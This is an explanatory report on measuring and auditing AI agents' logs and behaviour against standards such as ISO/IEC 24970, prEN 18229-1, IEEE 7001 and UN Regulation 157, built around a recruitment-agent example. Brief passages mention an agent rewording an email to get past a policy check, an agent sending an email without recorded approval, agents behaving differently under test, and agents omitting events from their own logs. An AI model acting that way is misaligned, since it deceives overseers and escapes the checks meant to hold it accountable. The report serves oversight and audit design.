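Log coverage is the share of an agent's actions that appear in its log. To calculate it, an auditor needs to know what the agent did without relying on the log. One solution is to watch a boundary that the actions must cross and that the supplier does not control, such as the employer's mail server. If B is the set of actions seen at the boundary and L is the set of actions in the log, then

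coverage = |L ∩ B| / |B|

or the number of actions in both sets divided by the number seen at the boundary.

Suppose the outside records show 781 actions for one vacancy: 400 background checks, one ranking request and 380 rejection emails. The auditor finds log entries for 399 of the checks and 376 of the emails, but none for the ranking request. Overall coverage is 775/781, or 99.2%, even though the missing ranking request probably mattered more to the applicants than all the other actions. The auditor can see the gap by calculating coverage by type, which gives 99.8% for checks, 98.9% for emails and 0% for delegation (the ranking request).

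The log and the mail server's records need a shared identifier so that an auditor can match individual messages, because their totals could agree even if the log were missing some. For example, both could show 380 emails if the log omitted four real messages but the software recorded four retries as separate messages.

Coverage also depends on where the boundary is. If the agent reads applications inside the supplier's own system, no outsider sees it do so. If it can also send messages through a second, unmonitored email account, those messages are missing from both B and L, and coverage can still be 100%.

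The attribution rate is the share of recorded actions that the log links to a particular agent, its version, and the person or agent that authorised the action. Suppose 710 of the 775 matched entries have all three, and the other 65 show only a shared account called "HR system". The attribution rate is then 710/775, or 91.6%, but it falls to 90.9% as a share of the 781 actions at the boundary. The standard has to specify which denominator to use, or suppliers will choose 775, which gives the higher rate. The auditor should also check a sample of the names, since a log can attribute an action to the wrong person.

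Neither ratio measures whether anyone can understand the log. To test this, a laboratory could stage 50 runs and keep its own full recording of each. An outside auditor would receive only the agent's log and answer fixed questions about every run, such as what the background check returned, which version ranked the candidate and whether approval came before the rejection. A run counts as correctly reconstructed if every answer matches the laboratory's recording. If the auditor correctly reconstructs 46 of the 50 runs, the reconstruction rate is 92%.

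With only 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for that figure extends from about 81% to 97%, so an auditor could not tell from this result whether the agent met a 90% threshold. A standard should specify whether the threshold applies to the observed rate or to the lower end of the interval. Using the lower end is stricter and gives suppliers a reason to pay for more runs.

Agreement between auditors needs similar care. Suppose two auditors judge the same 50 runs. They both find conformity in 42 and nonconformity in two, and they disagree about six, with each auditor the stricter one in three cases. They agree on 88% of the runs. But each finds conformity 90% of the time, so even if they judged at random at those rates they would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

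κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A score of zero means the auditors agree no more often than by chance, and one means perfect agreement. The auditors agree on most of the easy cases but on few of the cases that could lead to a finding of nonconformity.

### Hash chains

All these measures assume that nobody has changed the log since the agent ran. A hash chain lets an auditor check this. A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns any text into a string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same one. The logging software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

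h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function and h_0 is an agreed starting value.

Suppose a log has 1,181 entries and an employee changes entry 600 from "not approved" to "approved". An auditor who recalculates the chain will get a hash that differs from the stored h_600. Because each hash depends on the one before it, every later hash will also differ from its stored value.

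An employee who can edit the whole log could also recalculate the last 582 hashes. The new chain would be consistent, and only someone with a copy of the original final hash could detect the change. A standard that requires a hash chain should therefore require the supplier to deposit the latest hash with an outsider, and specify how often. If the supplier does so once a day, the employee has up to a day to rewrite new entries unnoticed.

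The chain cannot reveal an event that the software never logged, because each hash depends only on the entries that exist. If the harness writes nothing about the ranking request, the chain continues with the next event and passes the check. An entry that was false from the start also passes. Auditors need outside evidence, such as the boundary records, to find a missing event. This is easier if the outside system numbers its events and the log has to include those numbers, because an auditor who sees message 87 followed by message 89 knows that message 88 is missing.

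### What a clean test proves

A tester might also want to know how often the agent sends a rejection without approval. Suppose the tester runs the agent n times and sees no failures. If the chance of failure on each run is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, 3,000 clean runs put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. If each run covers one rejection and the employer sends 380 for each vacancy, an agent failing at that rate would send at least one unapproved rejection in nearly a third of vacancies. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean runs.

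No number of tests can verify that an agent will never do something. A committee that wants a testable requirement has to write something like "no failures in 3,000 runs under these conditions", and accept that the agent could still fail in other runs. For very rare failures, the "reasonably short time" rule in Part 2 may prevent the committee from setting a test requirement at all.

The formula also assumes that runs are independent and that the tester notices every failure, and both assumptions are easy to break with agents. If the tester puts 30 applications through the agent 100 times each, and failures depend mostly on the application, the 3,000 runs provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the bound rises to about 3/30, or 10%. Even with 3,000 independent runs, a check that catches only half of the failures doubles the bound to 20 in 10,000.

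A supplier can weaken the result by choosing what to report. Suppose it has ten versions of the agent, each of which fails once in 1,000 runs. Each has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-run test, but there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The supplier should have to name the version and the number of runs before testing starts. The result also stops applying when the supplier changes the language model, and it may not hold in real use if the applications differ from the test set or the agent behaves differently under test.

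### IEEE 7001 and levels of transparency

IEEE 7001 is meant to make transparency, a vague property, testable for every kind of autonomous system, from robot toys to loan software. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard, which defines transparency as the transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of an action, in a form the recipient can understand. Because an accident investigator and a patient with a care robot need different information, the draft has separate scales for end users, the general public, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

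Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. An assessor decides whether the property that a level requires is demonstrably present, and doesn't have to measure how much of it there is. In shortened form, and for robots only, Winfield and colleagues give these levels for two of the groups:

| Level | Incident investigators | End users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for playback | A manual explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances |
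| 2 | A log holds sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs, with dates and times | The manual is an interactive simulation |
| 3 | The log also holds high-level decisions and follows an existing open or industry standard | The user can ask "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | The log also holds the reasons for those decisions | The user can ask "what would you do if...?" |
| 5 | Investigators also get tools to visualise the log | Not defined |

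The levels for investigators are cumulative, but those for users don't have to be, so a designer can offer users the simulation without the written manual. Level 1 for the public requires a robot to identify itself as a machine. Level 2 for lawyers requires an ethical risk assessment that they can see.

IEEE (2022) published the standard in March, and the final version still has five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The working group could agree on demanding levels partly because no company has to reach them. Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with no log could comply by having a good manual. Winfield and colleagues accept that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading and want assessors to report the level for each group.

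Two fictional products illustrate the method. A robot teddy bear scores 2 for investigators because its designers added a data logger, after a risk assessment found that accidents would be almost impossible to investigate without one. The imaginary manufacturer of a hospital vacuum cleaner chooses level 3 and explains that it doesn't need level 4 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The second example is useful for agents because the manufacturer has to justify what it leaves out.

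Winfield and colleagues hoped that people would apply IEEE 7001 to real systems and write specialised versions for fields such as vehicles and healthcare. There is little public evidence of either. The standard gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, so a supplier of recruitment agents has little to gain from an assessment unless a customer asks for one.

In 2021, the "why did you just do that?" function in the scales was beyond the state of the art in robotics. An agent built on a language model can now answer that question fluently and log a reason for every decision, so an assessor would find both functions present. But the agent can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision, and a test that checks only whether an answer exists will not detect this. The draft's definition does require honest information, which is much harder to check.

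The levels could still help with contracts. The employer could require both the supplier and the ranking vendor to meet level 3 for investigators, which is clearer than asking for "full transparency". The employer would also have to name a log format, because the draft describes the recorder only in general terms.

### UN Regulation 157 and its list of events

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is much more specific. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a vehicle and control its speed for long periods without the driver's input. These systems can operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes from January 2023.

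Every vehicle with such a system must carry a recorder, officially a "data storage system for automated driving". Under the 2023 text, it has to store 16 types of event:

- activation of the system;
- deactivation, and whether the driver used the off control, the steering, the accelerator or the brake;
- a demand that the driver take over, with one of eight reasons, such as a planned exit, an absent or unbuckled driver, or a system failure;
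- reduction or suppression of the driver's input;
- the start and the end of an emergency manoeuvre (two types);
- a trigger signal for the vehicle's separate crash recorder;
- a detected collision;
- a minimum-risk manoeuvre, which the system performs if, for example, the driver does not respond to a demand to take over;
- a severe failure of the lane-keeping system;
- a severe failure of the vehicle;
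- the start, the end and the abandonment of a lane change (three types);
- the start and the end of an intentional lane crossing (two types).

Each entry must show the type of event, the reason where the list gives one, the date, and the time to the second with its time zone. The time must be accurate to within one second, and it must be possible to identify the software version that was running. If several entries have the same time, the record must show their order.

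This last rule could resolve the argument over timestamps in approval records. A sequence number would show whether an approval came before a rejection even if both had the same timestamp, and it costs less than a more accurate clock.

The storage rules are just as practical. The recorder must overwrite the oldest data first when its memory is full. In cars and vans, the data must remain retrievable after an impact as severe as those in the UN's crash-test regulations, and investigators must be able to read it through a standard port even without the vehicle's main power. The recorder must also be able to signal to the lane-keeping system that it is working.

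Even this text is vague and awkward in places. It requires "adequate protection against manipulation" without defining "adequate". It sets no minimum storage capacity, although a footnote mentions a proposal for 2,500 timestamps, or about six months of use. One paragraph requires the recorder to store the start of a lane change "only" if it happens within 30 seconds before an event such as a collision, and the next paragraph "only" if it happens within five seconds before the driver overrides the system. A tester could reasonably ask whether either condition is enough or both must hold.

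Governments have corrected at least one such problem quickly. In the 2023 text, a lane change "procedure" begins when the indicators come on, and a lane change "manoeuvre" begins when a front tyre crosses the line. The list originally required an entry for an abandoned procedure, which could include a car that signalled and then stayed in its lane. The UN forum adopted a change from "procedure" to "manoeuvre" in March 2023, nine months after adopting the original wording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules.

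On the shortened IEEE scale for robots, the recorder that Regulation 157 requires in a lane-keeping car would score 0 for investigators. It does not record the surroundings for playback, so it misses level 1, and because the levels are cumulative it can't reach a higher one. Yet it stores some of the system's high-level decisions and the reasons for them, which belong to levels 3 and 4. The recorder would be very useful to an investigator who wants to know whether the driver or the system was in control, but a single scale can't easily measure the value of a record designed to answer one question well.

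### Why the car list worked and what agents can borrow

The UN defines the recorder's purpose narrowly, as determining the interactions between the lane-keeping system and the driver. Because only the system or the human can be driving, a few kinds of handover cover most of what an investigator needs. Winfield and colleagues report that the IEEE group, by contrast, sometimes found it hard to foresee what people would want transparency for, and that without a purpose it struggled to decide what to require or how to measure it.

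The regulation also defines many of the events that the recorder stores. For example, an emergency manoeuvre responds to an imminent collision risk, defined as a collision that braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid. An engineer can therefore work out when the recorder should make an entry. A list of agent events would need equally firm definitions of "delegation" and "approval". If a manager approves a list of fifty rejections with one click, one supplier might log one approval and another fifty.

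Measurable requirements depend on the power to set and enforce them, as well as on good drafting. Before a lane-keeping vehicle can be approved for sale, an outside testing organisation, called a technical service, must check that it satisfies the recorder rules, whereas the provider of the recruitment agent checks its own product. Governments, not standards bodies, vote on UN regulations, so they can choose a figure that industry dislikes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in March 2026 the UN group on vehicle recorders chose ten samples a second over two for a planned revision of the crash-recorder rules, although industry had objected to the burden. A consensus committee with the same disagreement would have had a strong incentive to settle on vague wording such as "at an appropriate rate".

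Wider uses of automation have required much more data. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that governments adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The secretary of the responsible UN working party expected them to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The UN group's April guidance for the new recorders combines a list of events with continuous data about the vehicle's movement and sensors around a trigger such as a collision. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April proposal to require camera images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. CLEPA, the car suppliers' association, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive recording would raise storage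 costs and complicate vehicle designs.

One team prepared for those rules in a way that would also suit agents. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, written for the UK government, Chen and Hynd (2025) describe how engineers listed the data an automated vehicle could provide and asked collision investigators which items were essential and which were only nice to have. They then drafted a specification for each priority item, checked that existing technology could supply it, and used imagined incidents to show why it was necessary. A committee on agents could start from the rejected applicant's complaint and ask an auditor which entries would resolve it.

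Some of the car rules transfer almost directly. Logging a "policy check blocked the action" event, with its reason and place in the sequence, would have revealed the agent that reworded its email to get past a check. Recording the software version is equally useful, but harder for a supplier that rents its language model from another company, because the supplier may not know when the model changes. A recruitment agent could also be set not to start when its log is not working.

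The storage rules for cars transfer less well to hiring agents. At 1,181 actions for each vacancy, a recorder with room for 2,500 timestamps would start overwriting the first vacancy's records during the third. Text storage is cheap enough to solve that problem, but the triggers for saving detailed data are harder to copy. A car can discard the details of an ordinary lane change after 30 seconds because a collision is detected immediately. A rejection looks like any other action in the log until the applicant complains, perhaps months later, so the supplier has to keep the details of all 380 rejections.

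## What the draft logging standards would record about an agent

A carmaker can look up the 16 events that a lane-keeping system's recorder has to store. The supplier of the recruitment agent has no such list, only a few articles of the AI Act and two drafts, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1, which leave most of the choices to the supplier.

### What the AI Act requires of logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, monitoring the product after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The Act specifies what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, and not for other uses such as hiring. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrotechnical association VDE, lists the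 minimum contents: when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

China's rules are just as general. Its AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0, quoted in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, tells operators of large models to keep logs of "system and user activities".

Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months, unless another law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If the provider runs the agent on its own servers, the employer deploying it may control little more than its own email records. An applicant who complains in the seventh month could find that both companies have lawfully deleted their logs, unless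 the agent's purpose required keeping them longer.

An authority can obtain the provider's logs through a reasoned request under Article 21. The Act gives the applicant no such access, but Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The employer would have to explain the agent's role and the main elements of the decision. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that this right has applied since 2 August 2026, while the logging duty starts 16 months later. Until then, an employer may owe an applicant an explanation even though the Act does not require anyone to keep the records behind it.

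*Agentic process evidence* (2026) treats human oversight as a separate duty under Article 14, and logging does not replace it. For example, a complete record of 380 rejections would not show that anyone could have stopped them.

### ISO/IEC 24970: triggers and contents

The standards bodies sell both drafts and offer only the opening pages for free. For ISO/IEC 24970, the free text comes from the November 2025 draft and ends in clause 6. A German contents page, DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), lists the headings of the later clauses, and VDE summarises those clauses. The final draft of 2026 may differ.

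In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Much of the free text uses "can", so an auditor could not cite those sentences in a finding of nonconformity.

This draft defines a logging component as the part that generates, captures, formats, stores or manages log data. It can be inside the AI system or outside it, for example in a separate audit service. The draft does not require an outside component, though one could give an auditor the independent record needed to measure log coverage.

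The events that start logging, called triggers, fall into three groups:

- **Operation:** software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests, the outcomes of those requests and the transmission of user information.
- **Automated monitoring:** adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs from outside the system's domain, model drift (a change in the model's performance over time) and logging during model development.
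- **Human oversight:** interventions by users or operators, in VDE's summary.

The draft has no heading for tool calls or delegations, but its text allows for logging both. In CEN-CENELEC's edition, clause 5 lists "decision handoffs" between AI systems as a possible source of log data. Clause 6 adds communication between the system and its components, and the use of stored or external data. A background check fits the last description well. A log "can" include all of these, but the supplier decides whether it does.

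The supplier must consider risk when it decides which events to detect, which of them are relevant and which relevant events to log. The log must also let people trace connections between events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. A supplier that doesn't want to link each background check to the resulting rejection could therefore argue that any one of these conditions isn't met.

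The argument over timestamps in the approval-records example is realistic. The draft recommends timestamps and the ISO 8601 date format but does not require either. It says a timestamp shall have "an accuracy and precision as appropriate" for the type of event and its role, and ISO and IEC's own drafting rules give similar wording as an example of what to avoid. The draft does require the supplier's technical documentation to explain and justify the chosen accuracy, as applicable, which gives an auditor something to check. It only recommends keeping entries in the order of events where feasible, whereas UN Regulation 157 requires the car's record to show the order of entries with the same time. An auditor who could not tell whether an approval came before a rejection might therefore have no nonconformity to report.

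Clause 8 separates required information from recommended information, but VDE's summary lists them together. Most of the listed items concern errors: the error code, message, severity and impact, the operation that failed, any retries, and the steps taken to recover. The summary also mentions timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. This information would help an engineer whose background-check service had crashed. It is less useful to the job applicant, who may be complaining about an agent that ran without technical faults. The draft defines an error as a discrepancy from a true, specified or theoretically correct value, so a disputed ranking may not count as an error, because nobody has specified the applicant's correct rank.

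Clause 9 covers storage and access. Suppliers need not keep every log indefinitely, but logs that a law requires need persistent storage and secure backups. A governance scheme, the draft's term for a set of adopted rules, determines who can read, write or delete entries. A third party can have access only if it has permission and guarantees that it will store the data securely and delete it when no longer needed. These conditions protect applicants' data from mishandling by an auditor, but in VDE's summary they do not require the ranking vendor to give any data to an auditor that meets them.

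The draft ends with an information model, which is a sample data structure with a table of event models. The annex containing the model is informative, so a supplier can follow, adapt or ignore it. Two suppliers could both conform to the standard and produce logs that no single program can read.

*AI system logging*, an early proposal for an AI logging standard posted by the British standards body BSI, was more ambitious than the 2025 draft. It was based on a November 2022 version of the Act and asked for technical formats and machine-readable schemas, perhaps with an open-source library. AI auditors had told its author that they had trouble with the definitions of metrics and with the way companies sent them technical evidence. The author thought that logging based on a system's actual risks was impossible, and wanted a common format that companies could extend. The 2025 draft instead bases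 the log's contents on risk and includes a common format only as an example.

### prEN 18229-1: events and levels of traceability

CEN-CENELEC's May 2026 draft defines an event very broadly, as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. This last part could be valuable for agents. If the employer's procedure calls for a manager's approval and none arrives before the rejection goes out, the agent could log the absence as an event. An auditor could then find the missing approval directly instead of inferring it from a gap in the record.

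The examples that follow are less suited to agents. They include temperatures, switches that turn from "on" to "off", processor use, the accuracy of predictions and changes in security status. Changes in inputs "from connected systems or devices" could cover the result of a background check, but the examples seem intended for industrial equipment.

CEN-CENELEC's note on traceability under Article 12 has more serious consequences for the complaint. Under its definition, the logs need only support a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning, one that lets an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The note does not mention the applicant or the employer. The agent could be the right version, do nothing except rank candidates and still rank this one unfairly. A log that met the definition might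 contain no explanation of the rank of 212.

The provider then has to determine a level of traceability appropriate to the intended purpose. To do this, it answers a table of questions about the hazardous situations it has identified, and some answers trigger extra requirements. The first question is whether any of the associated harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The freely available text ends in this row, but the contents page lists a second table summarising the events to log.

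The supplier has to decide whether losing a job opportunity is irreversible. The employer has filled the vacancy, which suggests that it is, but a supplier could argue that compensation a court might award is a remedy. The decision could change the log retention period by years. CEN-CENELEC counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even when the person is unaware of it, and an applicant might learn only much later that candidates of a certain age rarely got past the agent. If the loss is treated as irreversible, six months would be far too short. The row gives no number of months, so two suppliers could choose different retention periods for the same agent and each document its reasons.

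CEN-CENELEC's contents list for the draft also includes a clause on events that indicate a potential substantial modification. Such a modification is a change that the provider did not plan in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For the recruitment agent, plausible signs would be a new language model, permission to use a new tool, or an instruction to evaluate existing staff instead of candidates. Such an instruction is hard to detect because it arrives as ordinary text, and a log that records only that a user made a request, not what the request said, would miss it.

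Remote biometric identification has its own clause, with separate headings for the period of use, the input data and the people who review results. These headings follow the list in Article 12, which gave the committee specific legal requirements to work from.

### How the two drafts fit together

Smith describes ISO/IEC 24970 as the technical layer and prEN 18229-1 as the regulatory layer, which connects the technical work to the AI Act and would create the presumption of conformity. The European draft cites ISO/IEC 24970 as a normative reference, which makes some or all of that standard's content part of the draft's requirements. A supplier that followed the European standard would therefore also have to follow ISO/IEC 24970 where the European text relies on it.

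The European draft also makes normative references to EN 18286 on quality management and prEN 18228 on risk management. The reference to prEN 18228 matters a great deal because the risk analysis determines most of what an agent logs. ISO/IEC 24970 cites prEN 18228 only as an example, alongside the international standard ISO/IEC 23894. A company following only the international text could choose a method that gives weight to its own business risks, and its log might be good for explaining why a customer left. Under the European draft, the supplier has to look for harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the same rule on selecting events can produce a different log for the same agent.

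A supplier also cannot be sure which risk analysis will determine its log until CEN-CENELEC finishes prEN 18228. In the catalogue, the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 is due two weeks after the logging standard that relies on it, which leaves little room for delay.

The scope of the European draft has changed too. In April, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) described prEN 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight for all AI systems, including autonomous ones that work in many steps. The draft that went to enquiry in May covers only logging. It could help an auditor establish that a manager clicked "approve", but it no longer covers whether the manager had enough time and information to disagree.

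### The recruitment agent, action by action

The table applies the public parts of both drafts to the vacancy with 400 applications. A named trigger is an event with its own heading in ISO/IEC 24970. These events are the most likely to need a log entry, although the general rule on selecting events by risk also applies to them.

| What happens | Status of a log entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The employer asks the agent to fill the job | Named trigger | User request |
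| The agent reads an application (400 times) | Left to the risk analysis | Inputs matter if they are relevant to detecting an event; an outlier is a named trigger |
| A background check succeeds (400 times) | Left to the risk analysis | External data is a possible source |
| A background check fails and the agent retries | Named trigger | Software error |
| The agent delegates the ranking (once) | Left to the risk analysis | A decision handoff is a possible source |
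| The vendor's agent puts the applicant 212th | Left to the risk analysis; the vendor's log depends on the vendor's own analysis | Outputs and decisions are possible contents |
| The reason for that rank | Unaddressed | No public clause requires reasons |
| A manager approves a rejection | Named trigger if approval counts as an intervention | Human oversight |
| The agent sends a rejection (380 times) | Left to the risk analysis, unless it counts as the outcome of a user request | Outputs; user request outcome |
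| The supplier changes the language model | Covered if it signals a potential substantial modification | prEN 18229-1 |

The public text firmly requires only that the agent be technically able to log events automatically. Whether any of the 1,181 actions needs an entry depends on the risk analysis.

The row on approval depends on what counts as an intervention. A manager who removes a candidate from the rejection list has clearly intervened, but a supplier could argue that one who approves all 380 names has not, because nothing changed. The log would then include the cases where human oversight altered the result and omit the far more common cases where it did not. An auditor would need the omitted cases to investigate whether managers were approving lists without reading them.

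Suppose two suppliers sell similar agents. The first identifies unfair rejection as a hazard. For a vacancy with 400 applicants, it logs each application and background-check result, the ranking request, the ranking it received, and the approval and email for each of the 380 rejections. That makes 1,562 entries, connected by a shared applicant number. The second supplier thinks mainly about malfunctions. For the same vacancy, it logs about a dozen entries, which cover the employer's request, the software version, three failed background checks with their retries, and a final message that 380 candidates were rejected.

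An auditor could use the first log to follow the applicant through the process and see the order of approval and rejection. The auditor could use the second to confirm which version ran, that it was being used for hiring, and that the errors were handled. The second log would contain nothing specific to the applicant unless one of the three failed checks was theirs.

The second supplier would have trouble defending its choice under the European draft. The AI Act lists hiring as high-risk, and CEN-CENELEC's definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights, so an auditor could object that a risk analysis that overlooked unfair rejection looked incomplete. But the auditor would be challenging the analysis without a list of required fields to cite, and the supplier could answer that its log satisfies the note on traceability because it can be used to verify the version and the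 purpose.

### What the applicant could find out

Even the first supplier's log shows only the ranking request and the ranking that came back, not how the vendor's agent produced it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as a general difficulty with Article 12. When several agents share a decision, the evidence is spread among them and no single log captures it all. The ranking vendor may have to keep its own log if its agent is a high-risk system, but the vendor could number candidates differently and record different events.

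A requirement on delegation can be simple. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions that providers can use to check their compliance. One is whether the log records the use of outside AI components, including the requests sent, the outputs returned and the component's identity or version, so that an investigator can reconstruct what each component contributed. If a committee changed "whether the log records" to "the log shall record", an auditor could check in a few minutes whether the log of the ranking request met the requirement.

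The approval entries are also weak evidence because the agent may have written them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that states that a person approves every external email. The agent, an authorisation server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway each keep records. For one email, all three records agree. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway logged delivery at 10:02:15. For another email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the agent's own chat window, but the server has no matching permission, so the email counts as unapproved under the firm's policy.

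Zhao found that the draft standards open to inspection describe what a system should record but not which records would settle a particular claim. The employer could fill that gap by deciding in advance what "a person approved every rejection" means, which period it covers, which records would prove it and who writes them. Other bodies have been more specific about what an approval entry should contain. *Agentic process evidence* quotes a requirement from OWASP, a software security non-profit, that asks for the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome.

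The applicant mainly wants to know why the rank was 212. If the log shows that the background check returned a ten-year-old debt and that the ranking agent received it, the debt is a possible cause, but the log does not prove that it affected the rank. To test this, an investigator could change one step, run the agent again and see whether the result changes.

Mahale shows that this is harder than it sounds, using an artificial chain of four steps. The second step retrieves information that decides the outcome, half directly and half through the fourth step, a tool call that usually copies the second. The first and third steps have no influence. If the investigator redoes the first step and reruns everything after it, the decisive retrieval also runs again and may return something different. The average change is −0.50 whether the investigator redoes the irrelevant first step or the decisive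 second one, so the test cannot distinguish them.

The investigator can avoid this by repeating the later steps with the same random choices as in the original run. The irrelevant steps then correctly show zero effect, but the decisive step also shows zero effect in about one run in ten, because its direct and indirect effects cancel out. The investigator also needs a record of the random choices, and the public clauses of the two drafts do not require one.

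More data would not settle every disagreement. On the same chain, Mahale compared two ways of identifying the responsible step. The result was the tool call in all 60 trials when the test was where the outcome became fixed, but the retrieval in 52 when the test was which step's own action made the most difference. Both answers are defensible, so an employer that told the applicant "the ranking agent caused your rejection" would also need to say which question it was answering, since a different method could point to the background check.

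A third standard, ISO/IEC 25870, could apply if the employer or supplier reports the rejection as an incident. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a set of slides by its project editor, Garris, describes a working draft that lists 36 data elements for an incident report. They fall into five categories, the largest of which describes the harm. The draft builds on a framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and covers near misses as well as actual harm. It leaves open when a company must report, who has to do it and who receives the report. The standard has a target date of October 2027. It would make reports easier to compare, but someone would still have to work out from the logs what the agent did.

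### Why the drafters left so much open

SC 42's main reason, given in the introduction to ISO/IEC 24970, is that logging needs often emerge only after deployment. The relevance of an event can also change with users' needs, operating conditions or interactions with other AI systems. An employer might add the ranking vendor's agent a year after buying the first one, and a fixed list written for the original product would not cover it. The drafters were also unsure whether AI systems could adapt their own logging or would need people to reconfigure it. An agent that chose what to log about itself could omit events an auditor needs to see.

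Another reason is that logging adds complexity, can slow the system down and increases its footprint, as the draft's introduction warns. The first supplier's 1,562 short entries would take little storage space, but the full text of every application, search result and model input would take far more, and someone would have to secure and search it all.

Privacy is the harder problem in recruitment. A complete log would contain 400 people's employment histories and background checks, including the debts of people who never complained. ISO/IEC 24970 allows suppliers to limit what they log, or how long they keep it, to avoid collecting unnecessary personal data. It also includes de-identification, which removes the link between the data and the person. Full de-identification would protect applicants if the log leaked, but it would also prevent an auditor from finding a particular applicant's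 entries. A supplier could instead identify applicants by number in the log and keep the list of matching names separately, with stricter access.

These are good reasons for letting suppliers choose many of the events, since a tool that checks the weather does not need the same log as one that checks criminal records. They are weaker reasons for only recommending an order of entries, or for not making delegation trigger a log entry. Even without predicting how employers would use agents, the committee could have known that an auditor would want to see when one system handed a decision to another. Requiring a few fields for each handoff (the sender, the recipient, the time, the versions and a shared reference number) would reveal almost nothing about the applicants and add one entry to the log of the whole vacancy.

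## Why an agent's behaviour is harder to specify than its records

An auditor can check a log entry by reading it, but checking an agent's behaviour also requires tests. A committee that writes behavioural requirements faces six obstacles.

### Different results from the same agent

Even the best language models answer easy questions inconsistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find simple. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The exam consists of questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so everyday error rates are probably lower. But each question needs only one reply, while an agent takes many steps. If each of 20 steps had a 97% chance of being right, and the agent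 could not correct a mistake, it would get all 20 right in about 54% of runs.

Agents vary in the same way. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), 12 models each attempted 73 aircraft emergency tasks three times. In 30.6% of the 876 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. An average success rate can hide this variation. One agent in *ComponentBench* (2026) passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs, yet 17.3% of the tasks, about 48, had a different outcome the second time. A recruitment agent could likewise reject 380 people in each of two runs, but not all the same people.

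Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from accuracy:

C = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

An agent's consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two recruitment agents each judge 95% of 400 applications correctly. Agent A misjudges the same 20 people every time, so its consistency is 1 even though it is wrong about them. Agent B has a 5% chance of misjudging each person on each run, so over many runs its consistency is 0.9², or 0.81. An auditor who finds agent A's 20 errors has found them all, but agent B will misjudge different people on the next run.

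Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two task sets and found only small gains in overall reliability over 24 months of releases. They turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words where possible, but results still varied, which they attribute to causes such as the load on the provider's servers.

A committee can allow for variation by setting the number of runs and the share that must succeed. The rule of three gives the number of runs without failure needed to show that the failure rate is low. Newer models can also be very consistent on some tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks five times each. It fully completed 42 of them every time and never fully completed six. But *CWE-bench* (2026) gave agents four attempts at each of 250 security repairs, and GPT-6 Astra had both successes and failures on 44 of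 them, while Claude Opus 5.5 did on 66. A requirement therefore has to specify the kind of task, because a model's consistency on one kind is weak evidence that it will be consistent on another.

### Faults in the tests

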